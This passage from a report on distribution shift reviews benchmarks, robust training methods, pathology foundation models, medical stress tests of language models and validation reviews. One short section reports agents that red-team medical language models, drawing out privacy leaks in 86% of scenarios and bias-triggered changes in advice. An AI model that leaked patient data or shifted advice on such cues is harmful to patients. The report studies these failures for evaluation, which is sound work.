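It makes sense for a benchmark that compares remedies to leave out datasets on which models lose little accuracy, because they leave little to remedy. But the size of the drops is then partly a result of the selection. For *Wild-Time*, Yao and colleagues also tried a range of dates for dividing each dataset into past and future, and kept the date that gave the largest drop.

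Koh and colleagues' appendix covers shifts that they examined and rejected. Several are as realistic as the ones in the benchmark.

| Shift | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Recognising objects in driving scenes, from New York to California | −1.0 |
| Recognising objects in driving scenes, from all hours to outside daytime | +2.6 |
| Amazon star ratings, from 2000–2013 to 2014–2018 | −1.1 in the worst year |
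| Yelp star ratings, from 2006–2013 to 2014–2019 | about −3 in the worst year |
| Amazon star ratings, from four product categories to pet supplies | −2.0 |
| Amazon star ratings, from four product categories to clothing | −7.8 |

The review results compare the old model with one trained on the new years or category, while the driving results compare one model's scores on familiar and new scenes. The driving task was also easy, since the model only had to detect whether a picture contained a car, a bicycle or one of seven other things. Other researchers found larger losses on the same driving data when a model had to locate each object, which is harder at night.

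Clothing was one of the few product categories with a large loss of accuracy. Training on four categories instead of books alone, with the same number of reviews, gave slightly better results on most categories absent from the training data.

Another rejected dataset, of people New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, shows that a large difference between groups need not come from distribution shift. At a threshold that found 60% of the weapons, 36% of the model's alerts were right for White pedestrians and 14% for Black pedestrians. When Koh and colleagues trained a model only on stops of Black pedestrians, the figure for that group was 13%. Black and Hispanic people made up over 90% of the stops, so unfamiliar data could not have been the problem. The researchers suggest that biased policing had made the records for some groups less informative.

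Performance did fall on at least one task in the appendix, which was to predict where a protein called MAX binds to DNA in new types of cell. Average precision was 68.3 on the training cell types and 45.0 in liver cells. A model trained on liver cells reached only 57.6, so nearly half of the apparent loss came from liver data being harder. Koh and colleagues left this task out of the benchmark because results varied too much between cell types and training runs.

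Combining the appendix with the benchmark would not give a typical loss, because neither is a random sample of real shifts. The insurance-claims study by Ji and colleagues is a better guide to how often harm occurs, because it did not select tasks by the size of the drop. In that study, about one task in ten was clearly affected.

### Training methods designed for robustness

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error over all its training examples, wherever they came from. Koh and colleagues compared it with three methods that use information about the source of each example:

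- CORAL penalises a model if its internal features have different averages or patterns of variation in different sources.
- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) penalises features that would need a different final decision rule in each source.
- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates training on the source or group with the largest error.

The methods rarely helped. They were based on the idea that a feature that works equally well at three hospitals is more likely to work at a fourth.

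| Out-of-distribution score | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour tissue | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Land use | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Village wealth | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Toxic comments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

CORAL, IRM and Group DRO beat ordinary training on toxic comments but on none of the other five tasks. The toxic comments task involved neglected groups within familiar data, the problem Group DRO was designed to solve. CORAL and IRM improved results there only because the researchers' versions also showed the model more examples from small groups. On the molecule task, the penalties were so restrictive that the models fitted even their training data poorly.

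A penalty can also remove useful information. In the cell-image task, biological processes that differ between laboratory batches may also help identify the genetic treatment. A model that ignored everything that varied by batch would lose some of that information.

On the cell-image task, the standard WILDS model identified 29.9% of treatments in new batches, while the best entrants in an earlier public competition with the same underlying images identified almost all of them. These entrants used larger networks, combined two images of each sample, and learned from samples with known treatments in the new batches. Some also exploited the fixed layout of the experiments. Part of this success would not carry over to another laboratory, but it shows that the accuracy gap a benchmark measures depends strongly on the methods its rules allow.

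*Wild-Time* tested ordinary training and 12 alternatives, two of which worked only on images. The table compares ordinary training with whichever method did best on each task.

| Task | Ordinary training | Best method | Its score | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photographs | 79.5% | SWA | 84.3% | 26% |
| Land use | 54.1% | Ordinary training | 54.1% | 0% |
| Hospital readmission | 61.3% | EWC | 66.4% | 43% |
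| Death in hospital (AUC) | 0.73 | CORAL | 0.78 | 28% |
| News headlines | 70.4% | Mixup | 71.2% | 8% |
| Research papers | 45.9% | EWC | 50.4% | 57% |

SWA averages a network's weights from several points in its training, and mixup trains on blends of two examples. EWC trains on one period after another and discourages large changes to weights that mattered for earlier periods. Training in chronological order gives the most recent data more influence, which probably explains why EWC did well on research papers.

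These gains would be hard to obtain in practice, because someone would have to know in advance which method suits the task, and the wrong one could make the model perform worse. EWC was the best method on two tasks, but it lowered accuracy on land use to 44.0% and the AUC for death in hospital to 0.62. The results for deaths and yearbook photographs also varied so much between training runs that a five-point gain could be due to chance. Yao and colleagues conclude that no method was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

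### Tables of numbers and answers

Most hospital risk scores and credit models use tabular data, such as ages, test results and survey answers, instead of images or text. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks that use tabular data. It also required each task to show a statistically significant drop in accuracy. The results below are for a well-tuned set of decision trees, tested on familiar and new groups.

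| Prediction | What separates the training and test groups | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers the next question correctly | School | −34.5 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Estimated credit risk | −22.6 |
| Health insurance among people on low incomes | Disability status | −14.5 |
| Low graduation rate at a college | Type of institution | −11.2 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | −6.3 |
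| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | −6.1 |
| Readmission of patients with diabetes | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| High level of lead in a child's blood | Poverty level | −5.1 |
| Diabetes | Race | −4.5 |
| High blood pressure | Body-mass category | −4.4 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | Type of insurance | −3.4 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | −2.6 |
| Receipt of food stamps | Region | −2.4 |
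| Unemployment | Education level | −1.3 |
| Income of $56,000 or more | Region | −1.3 |

The median drop was 5.1 points, and drops on the seven medical tasks ranged from 3.4 to 6.3. The three tasks that changed only the region had drops of less than three points each. Some of the largest drops came from severe tests, such as separating borrowers by their estimated credit risk, which a lender would seldom do when training a model.

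Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including neural networks designed for tables and several robust training methods, and found that none consistently beat the standard ones. Some robust methods narrowed the gap between familiar and new groups, but by lowering accuracy on the familiar groups, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean that accuracy improved for any group.

The drop in accuracy was closely related to how much the frequency of the outcome changed. Accuracy on familiar data and the change in frequency together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on new data, across all the tasks and methods. A change in frequency can lower overall accuracy even if the model's accuracy on each kind of case stays the same. If a model is right about 60% of people who have a condition and 95% of those who don't, its overall accuracy is 88% when 20% of people have the condition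 and 77.5% when 50% have it.

This relationship does not show that changes in frequency caused the drops, because the inputs and their relation to the outcome usually change too. Methods designed to handle a change in frequency did not eliminate the drops in these tests, although the researchers gave them no information about the new groups. A hospital that knew its own rate of a condition could correct for the change more directly.

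Liu, Wang and colleagues designed WhyShift, a tabular benchmark released in 2023, to separate these causes. Across five datasets, they found that the most common type of shift was a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. The two findings are compatible. If diabetes is more common in a new group than age, weight and the other inputs would predict, both its frequency and its relation to those inputs have changed. Reweighting the old data would not correct a model for this change. The model would need new labelled cases or different inputs.

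## Whether large pretrained models still lose accuracy at new sites

Most of the models covered so far were trained for a single task on data collected for it. Developers now often start from a foundation model and adapt it with a modest number of labelled cases. If the foundation model was trained on data from many laboratories, a new hospital's data should differ less from what it was trained on. Research on tissue slides from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this reduces the loss of accuracy at new sites but has not eliminated it. Recent stress tests of general-purpose language models mostly measure other properties, such as whether a model gives the same answer twice.

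### What pathology models learn about the hospital

A pathology foundation model learns from small patches of digitised tissue slides, without diagnoses attached. It converts each patch into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Patches the model treats as similar get similar lists. A hospital can then train a simple classifier on the embeddings of its labelled slides.

This kind of training rewards a model for capturing whatever recurs in the images. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that this includes the effects of each laboratory's stains and scanners as well as the biology. If one hospital supplies mostly cancers and another mostly healthy tissue, a classifier built on the embeddings can predict cancer from the stain, much as the pneumonia models recognised the hospital from the X-ray.

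De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly ten public models encode the hospital. They used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and computed a robustness index:

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

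Both counts are totals over all the patches. An index above 1 means that a patch's neighbours share its cancer type more often than its hospital. Only one model, Virchow2, passed that mark, with an index of 1.2. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the cancer type and the hospital from the embeddings. Results for four of the other models were:

| Model | Robustness index | Accuracy, cancer type | Accuracy, hospital |
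|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |

UNI2-h had a higher index than UNI, but Phikon-v2 had a lower one than Phikon, so newer versions were not always better. The two Phikon models classified cancer type more accurately than the two UNI models, which led de Jong and colleagues to ask whether some of that accuracy depended on recognising the hospital and would be lost at a new hospital.

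### A second version of the index

The original index has a weakness. A neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the hospital adds one to the top and the bottom of the fraction, although it gives no clue about which of the two made the patches similar. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, used a revised index that ignores these neighbours, along with those that share neither. It keeps only the neighbours that match on one property:

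revised index = same disease, other hospital / (same disease, other hospital + other disease, same hospital)

Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has 50 neighbours. Forty are tumour patches from A, six are tumour patches from elsewhere and four are healthy patches from A. The original index is 46/44, or about 1.05, and the revised one is 6/10, or 0.6. The revised index runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the disease and the hospital have equal influence.

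PathoROB, the benchmark built around this index, has 28 classes of tissue and disease from 34 medical centres. Twenty models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), so scale seems to help. Developers of new models have begun to publish their PathoROB scores alongside accuracy, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work.

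Grisi and colleagues calculated the revised index separately for each of the benchmark's three collections. The spread was much wider on Camelyon, a set of lymph-node slides used to test whether models can tell tumour from normal tissue. The table shows six of their 20 pathology models and DINOv2-B, a model trained on ordinary photographs. The two middle columns give balanced accuracy when a patch's nearest neighbours vote on its label.

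| Model | Revised index | Tumour or normal | Hospital | Patches where the hospital dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.84 | 98.3% | 92.7% | 9.2% |
| Virchow2 | 0.81 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| UNI2-h | 0.52 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 37.0% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.38 | 97.9% | 99.0% | 47.0% |
| UNI | 0.11 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 0.01 | 97.1% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 0.56 | 91.9% | 91.2% | 34.5% |

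A low index means that hospital differences are large compared with disease differences in the embeddings, which could mislead a classifier trained on unbalanced data. It is not itself a diagnostic error, since all the pathology models in the table distinguish tumour from normal tissue almost perfectly, including those with an index near zero.

DINOv2-B was slightly worse than every pathology model at recognising tumours, but on this collection its embeddings were less dominated by the hospital than those of more than half the pathology models. Pretraining on tissue slides evidently led some models to encode more information about both laboratories and disease.

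The last column of the table comes from a measure that Grisi and colleagues designed because the index leaves out many patches. On Camelyon they used only the 11 nearest neighbours, which usually share both the patch's disease and its hospital. Such patches contribute nothing to the index, so UNI's 0.11 rests on fewer than a tenth of them. The new measure instead searches as far as necessary to find the five nearest patches of each informative kind, and compares their average distances:

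margin = (D − S) / (D + S)

Here S is the distance from a patch to patches with the same disease from other hospitals, and D is its distance to patches with a different disease from the same hospital. If D is 0.3 and S is 0.2, the margin is 0.2, which is the median for Virchow2. A negative margin means that the hospital matters more than the disease for that patch.

The new measure ranked the models in nearly the same order as the index, so the missing patches had not badly distorted the comparison. It also showed which patches were vulnerable within each model. For every pathology model, the tenth of patches with the lowest margins had a negative average margin on all three collections. But the typical patch had a negative margin for seven of the 20 models on Camelyon, for one on a collection of several cancer types and for none on slides of the oesophagus.

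### The effect on diagnosis

De Jong and colleagues traced some wrong classifications to the centre the patch came from. They used a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, and examined the neighbours responsible for each error. They checked only breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied, so by chance one in five of these neighbours should have come from the same centre as the patch. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2 it was above 95% among the closest neighbours.

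Grisi and colleagues tested the consequences more directly, using a method from PathoROB that resembles Zech and colleagues' experiment with varying pneumonia rates between two hospitals. They trained simple classifiers on embeddings while gradually increasing the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training data from zero to perfect. They reported each change in performance as a share of the classifier's margin over chance when hospital and diagnosis were uncorrelated.

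Models whose embeddings were less dominated by the hospital a patch came from lost less accuracy. The rank correlation between this dominance and the accuracy loss was 0.88 to 0.93 on test patches from the training hospitals, depending on the collection. It was lower at new hospitals, at 0.64 to 0.85, probably because other differences also affected the results there.

They repeated the test on prostate biopsies with four models that summarise a whole slide instead of a patch. The changes below are averages over the range of correlations, so the loss from a perfect correlation could be larger.

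| Model | Change in margin, training hospitals | Change in margin, new hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| MOOZY | −6.5% | +4.8% |
| PRISM | −7.8% | −8.3% |
| TITAN | −18.9% | −12.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | −24.5% | −10.7% |

These figures measure the harm from a shortcut that the researchers created, not the loss from moving to a new hospital. The baseline for each column is the classifier's score on the same group of hospitals without the shortcut. For Prov-GigaPath at new hospitals, that baseline was a balanced accuracy of only 0.548, so it could hardly fall further.

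### Whether they do better than older networks

Foundation models seem more robust than the networks they are replacing. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve pathology foundation models with ResNets, a standard older type of image network. They tested the models on images altered in eleven ways that could occur in a clinic, and on data chosen to be unlike the training data. The foundation models did better on both tests, but extra size helped little, and mid-sized models such as UNI2 and Virchow2 matched or beat bigger ones.

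Adding a few slides to the training data may recover some of the remaining loss. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, tested seven models under controlled changes of stain and scanner. UNI2, Virchow and TITAN performed well under these changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. That fits the WILDS result in which adding one slide from the new hospital recovered much of the lost accuracy.

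Correcting the images or embeddings afterwards has been less successful. Kömen and colleagues standardised the stain colours and adjusted the embeddings to remove differences between hospitals, but *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that accuracy still fell from one medical centre to another.

Further training the foundation model itself looks more promising. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a method that raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Every model's index rose, and their performance on other pathology tasks also improved. A higher index makes shortcuts less likely, but a hospital would still need to test the finished classifier on its own slides. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* cites an independent clinical benchmark in which the performance of public pathology models still varied appreciably between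 sites.

### Models pretrained on health records

Other foundation models learn from patients' records. They treat a medical history as a sequence of events, such as diagnosis codes, test results and drug orders, and learn to fill in missing events or predict the next ones. Developers then adapt them to predict particular outcomes, such as kidney injury. One of these models, Med-BERT, learned from the records of 28 million patients.

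Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, argues that pretraining has not solved shift, and describes these models' behaviour on new groups of patients as "poorly characterised". According to a review of 84 models that he cites, most had been evaluated on tasks that reveal little about their usefulness to a health system. He also writes that the advantage of pretraining shrinks on tasks with few labelled cases or with groups of patients who behave differently from one another. A new site often has few labelled cases of its own, so if he is right, pretraining would help less there, where a hospital would most want the help.

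Zheng is proposing a different kind of model, so he has a reason to stress the faults of existing ones. But even a very large model trained on patient records could fail as the Boston intensive-care models did after a change of record system, because a new hospital may use different codes for the same measurement. Training on more patients would help only if their records included the new codes. A common data format, such as the one the research network OHDSI developed, addresses this more directly.

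### Medical stress tests of general-purpose models

General-purpose language models are pretrained on far broader data than either slides or hospital records. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on several medical benchmarks. Broad training can therefore beat specialisation on test questions, but the comparison does not show whether the models perform equally well at different hospitals.

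Stress tests change the questions to see whether a model's performance holds up. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, used AI agents to look for weaknesses in 16 models:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4o, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini
- **Anthropic:** Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 and MedGemma
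- **DeepSeek:** DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1
- **Others:** HuatuoGPT-o1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Scout

The agents provoked privacy leaks in 86% of scenarios. In 81% of fairness tests, they changed a model's recommendation by adding details designed to trigger a bias. Widely used models produced invented or false content at rates above 74%.

The agents were trying to cause failures, so these rates are closer to an attacker's success rate than to the accuracy a model would lose in ordinary use at a new hospital. The models are also old. The newest dates from June 2025, and the three largest American developers have since released much stronger ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 series.

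*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The system did best on cases of intermediate urgency. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended care that was not urgent enough.

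That is a serious weakness, but the study had no original site to compare with, so it doesn't show a loss at a new site. The weakness does imply that the product's overall accuracy would depend on the mix of cases, so it could differ greatly between a service for minor complaints and an emergency telephone line.

Invented cases may also be easier or harder than real ones. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, notes that the test data do not always match routine clinical data in structure or completeness. An invented case usually contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas a real record may omit some and make others hard to find.

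### When the same model gives different answers

The medical review also distinguishes robustness (maintaining performance when conditions change) from reliability (giving consistent and dependable answers). In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of 18 recent general-purpose models using elementary questions not specific to medicine, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

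The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill but differ in, for instance, names or layout. At least three of four people had to answer the original correctly. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how often it would get all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

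| Model | Correct on a single attempt | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Some drop is inevitable because the stricter measure counts even one error in 16 as failure. A model that was right 97% of the time and made errors at random would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The best models did better because their errors were concentrated in a few questions.

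Distribution shift cannot explain these failures in the way it explains a drop in accuracy at a new hospital. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, even though the input was identical each time. The other half came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, but these were not concentrated in the variants. For the 12 best models, originals and variants were about equally difficult, with a difference of at most 4.5 percentage points in how often four attempts at one question were all correct.

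Failing one question was also only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in its family. When one of these 12 models made any error in a family, it usually did so on only one of the four questions. A model that lacked the skill altogether should have failed several. Some small changes did cause errors in many models, however. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three questions.

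The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. But the instability still makes it harder to compare hospitals. A conventional X-ray classifier normally gives the same image the same score each time, so one run at each site is enough. With a language model, a difference of a few points between two sites could come from run-to-run variation, and researchers would need to run each case several times to tell.

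### Questions newer than the model

A model can do well on published questions because its training data included them or close copies. Kelly and colleagues reduced this risk by writing new questions between May and July 2026 and keeping 432 of the 544 private. The best models' high scores on single attempts are therefore good evidence that they can answer simple questions they have not seen before.

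Some tasks, such as counting mugs, require no recent knowledge, but the right answer to a medical question can change after a model's training ends. Scale does not remove this kind of concept shift, since no amount of text from before the pandemic could have taught a model about COVID-19. With a language model, unlike an older risk score, a user can include a new guideline with the question instead of retraining the model, though the user has to know that the guideline has changed.

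## How large the loss usually is, and what the cases share

Many of the cases described so far are well known because the model did badly. Systematic reviews, which gather all the published tests on a subject that meet set criteria, give a better idea of the ordinary loss. In radiology and heart disease, the model in a typical published test loses roughly a tenth to a seventh of its margin over chance. Individual results range from a clear gain to an almost complete loss of that margin.

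### Reviews of medical imaging

Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022, *Radiology artificial intelligence*) reviewed 535 studies of deep learning in radiology from 2015 to 2019. Only 77 allowed a direct comparison between internal validation and a test at an outside institution. Performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% fall. In 60 of the 77 studies (78%), the drop was 10% or less.

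The 6% average mixes several measures. The most common task in the review was outlining an organ or tumour. Researchers usually score this by how well the model's outline overlaps an expert's, and guessing would not score 50% on that measure. Among studies that reported AUC, the median was 0.90. A 6% fall from there would leave about 0.84 or 0.85, a loss of 13% to 15% of the model's margin over the 0.50 expected from guessing.

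Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, found a similar pattern in 86 algorithms. On external data, 70 (81%) did worse, 42 (49%) lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 21 (24%) lost at least 0.10. The median loss was therefore just under 0.05, or about 12% of the margin over chance for a model that starts with an AUC of 0.90. The two reviews cover overlapping years and probably many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

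Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with a larger loss, so a developer could not have used their results to predict which algorithms would fail. The external datasets were usually smaller than the internal ones, so chance accounts for some of the spread. Yu and colleagues advise caution about algorithms that scored higher on external data, because leaked data or an unrepresentative set of patients could explain the gain.

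### Reviews of heart-disease models

The largest review covers simpler models, mostly regressions that predict outcomes such as death after heart surgery. *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) found 2,030 external validations of models published between 1990 and 2015. The median AUC was 0.77 in the data used to develop the models and 0.73 in new data. The median loss was 11.1% of the margin over chance, and the middle half of the results ranged from a loss of 32.4% to a gain of 2.7%.

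Wessler and colleagues write that 81% of the validations had a lower AUC than the original, but their counts of 795 validations with a fall and 352 without would make the share 69%. The lower figure fits better with their finding that at least a quarter of the validations improved by 2.7% or more.

The loss depended on how closely the new patients resembled those used to develop the model. Two clinicians compared each pair of populations on place of recruitment, entry criteria, treatment, period and length of follow-up. Gulati and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested 104 cardiovascular models on clinical trial data.

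| Similarity of the two populations | Median loss of margin, published validations | Median loss of margin, clinical trial data |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 3.7% | not used |
| Related | 9.0% | 30% |
| Distantly related | 17.2% | 55% |
| All | 11.1% | 49% |

The losses in the trial data were several times larger, partly because the case mix was narrower. Gulati and colleagues attributed about two thirds of the loss among the related pairs to the narrower case mix. For models of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and unstable angina), it explained nearly all of the loss. The median AUC of these models fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and even a perfectly valid model would have scored only 0.71 on the trial patients.

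The published validations may also be too favourable. Wessler and colleagues found that results were 9.8 percentage points better when developers reported the validation in the article that introduced the model than when unconnected researchers tested it later. Gulati and colleagues avoided selective reporting of good results by running every test themselves.

Even a modest loss of ranking ability can matter if the predicted risks are also wrong. Gulati and colleagues compared decisions based on each model with treating everyone or treating no one, at treatment thresholds from half to twice the average risk. In 120 of 132 tests (91%), the model led to worse decisions than the better of these two policies at one or more thresholds. When the threshold equalled the average risk, only 8% of the models led to worse decisions.

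Adjusting the models to the local outcome rate reduced the typical calibration error by 56% and lowered the share of potentially harmful models to 73%. Rescaling the effect of the predictors as well lowered that share to 53%. The researchers made and tested these adjustments on the same patients, so the benefit would probably be somewhat smaller for new patients.

### How much results vary for a single model

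The average loss is a poor guide to what a particular hospital should expect. The logistic version of EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model, was the most frequently validated model in Wessler and colleagues' review. Across 94 validations, its AUC ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.90. Some of that range is due to chance, because the median validation in the review included only 68 patients who had the outcome.

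A prediction interval is a better guide, since it estimates the range in which 95% of results from new settings should fall and allows for chance. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* gives such intervals for models that predict death. One clinical model, tested on 24 groups of patients, had a pooled AUC of 0.77 with an interval of 0.63 to 0.87. Its margin over the 0.5 expected from guessing would be almost three times as large at the top of that range as at the bottom. The best model, the 4C Mortality Score, had a pooled AUC of 0.80 and a narrower interval of 0.72 to 0.86, but it was tested on only six groups.

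The accuracy of a heart-failure model called GWTG-HF varied widely by region, according to *Regional Validation and Recalibration of Clinical Predictive Models*. Its AUC was 0.75 in the original data. In an international trial called EVEREST, it was 0.70 in North America, a loss of 20% of the margin above chance (0.5), and 0.54 in South America, a loss of 84%. The South American result is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.66. The median loss across three models and all regions was 35%. These patients were trial participants, so a narrower case mix may explain part of the loss.

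Reviews from 2026 show the same mixture of reassuring averages and wide variation:

- **Parkinson's disease:** Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, assessed 264 studies with a median accuracy of 95.3%. Only 20 had tested a model on outside data. Ten comparisons within studies were possible, and external performance was lower in eight.
- **Lupus:** Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, found a pooled sensitivity of 0.91, with a prediction interval from 0.56 to 0.99. Only nine of the 29 studies had an independent external test, and none reported calibration.
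- **Macular degeneration:** In *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, sensitivity was 0.91 in nine studies with external validation and 0.90 in five without it.
- **Melanoma of the eye:** *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes three studies with external tests. The AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 in one and from 0.849 to 0.861 in another, and fell from 0.885 to 0.880 in the third.

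The macular degeneration result compares two different sets of models, so it does not show that models kept their accuracy at new sites. The externally validated models might have scored even higher on their own data. The melanoma studies compare each model's accuracy on its own data with its accuracy on outside data, but three studies of a rare cancer are too few to outweigh the reviews of radiology and heart disease.

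### The cases on a common scale

The next table compares the main cases by margin over chance. "First score" means the score on data from the original source or period, or the developer's own figure. Every test was retrospective except the second breast-screening test, in which Google's system ran silently in working clinics.

| Case | First score | New score | Margin lost | What complicates the comparison |
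|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, two hospital systems to Indiana | 0.931 | 0.815 | 27% | Recognising the hospital inflated the first score |
| Pneumonia, Mount Sinai to NIH | 0.802 | 0.717 | 28% | Different labels and patients |
| Chest X-ray findings, NIH to Stanford | 0.857 | 0.824 | 9% | Better labels at Stanford |
| Chest X-ray findings, NIH to Hanoi | 0.829 | 0.893 | 19% gain | Better labels in Hanoi |
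| COVID-19 X-rays, first dataset to second | 0.992 | 0.76 | 47% | Image source revealed the diagnosis |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1, at Michigan | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | 50–61% | Different definition and timing of sepsis |
| Google breast screening, stored to live | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0% | Only 73 cancers in live use |
| Skin cancer, DeepDerm on Stanford photographs | 0.88 | 0.56 | 84% | Harder lesions |
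| Schizophrenia remission, one trial to another | 60% | 54% | 60% | Very small margin to begin with |
| Schizophrenia remission, US trial to European trial | 69.0% | 63.5% | 29% | Patients at different stages of illness |
| Tumour tissue, fourth hospital | 93.2% | 84.9% | 19% | Used to decide when training stopped |
| Tumour tissue, fifth hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | 53% | Chosen for its unusual slides |
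| Death in a Boston hospital, later years | 0.91 | 0.73 | 44% | Probable change of diagnosis codes |

Scores with a percentage sign are accuracy or balanced accuracy, and the others are AUCs. Six of the 13 results are losses above 32.4%, which would put them in the worst quarter of Wessler and colleagues' validations. The well-known cases are therefore a poor guide to the typical loss, though losses of their size are not rare.

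Case mix alone can produce a difference as large as many of these losses, as it did for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model within a single health system. A loss of about a third between two hospitals could therefore arise simply because one study included more people who were obviously well.

In several of the worst cases, the first score was too high to be a fair baseline, because the model had relied on a shortcut, used clinicians' own orders or been tested on images cut from the same slides as its training images. Such a model may never have performed that well anywhere, though a hospital that believed the first score would still be disappointed.

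Thresholds and predicted risks usually transferred worse than rankings, as with the breast-screening systems that recalled far too many women and the kidney-injury models whose risk estimates drifted. AUC measures only ranking, so a table of AUCs leaves out these failures, which staff often notice first.

Some of the sharpest failures followed changes in record-keeping or equipment rather than in patients, as with the Boston intensive-care records and the Scottish mammograms. People can sometimes fix such failures with little effort once they know the cause, for example by matching old codes to new ones. Where the images themselves differed, using a small amount of local data recovered part of the loss, as with the fifth hospital's tumour slides and the Stanford skin photographs.

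### Separating different patients from a changed relation

A hospital with a disappointing result needs to know whether its patients are unusual or the model's rule is wrong there. The simulation method that Gulati and colleagues used can separate these two explanations for a change in AUC, and Cai and colleagues' method can do so for accuracy. A newer approach reweights the new hospital's patients until, as a group, they resemble the patients the model was developed on.

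Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of ordinary patients and 30% of frail ones. At the original hospital, 20% of patients are frail, so the overall error is 14%. At a new hospital, 60% are frail and the error is 22%. An analyst can reweight the new hospital's patients so that frail ones count for 20% of the total. If the error returns to 14%, the loss came entirely from having more frail patients. If it stays at 22%, the model is making more mistakes on the same mix of patients, which suggests that the relation between patients' data and their outcomes has changed or that the model was never sound.

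Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, applied this idea to models predicting death within 30 days of a catheter-based heart-valve replacement. They used data from 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals and treated each hospital in turn as the new site for a model developed at the other four. Four of the five hospitals showed a gap between internal and external performance. After the researchers matched the patients, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four and persisted at the other.

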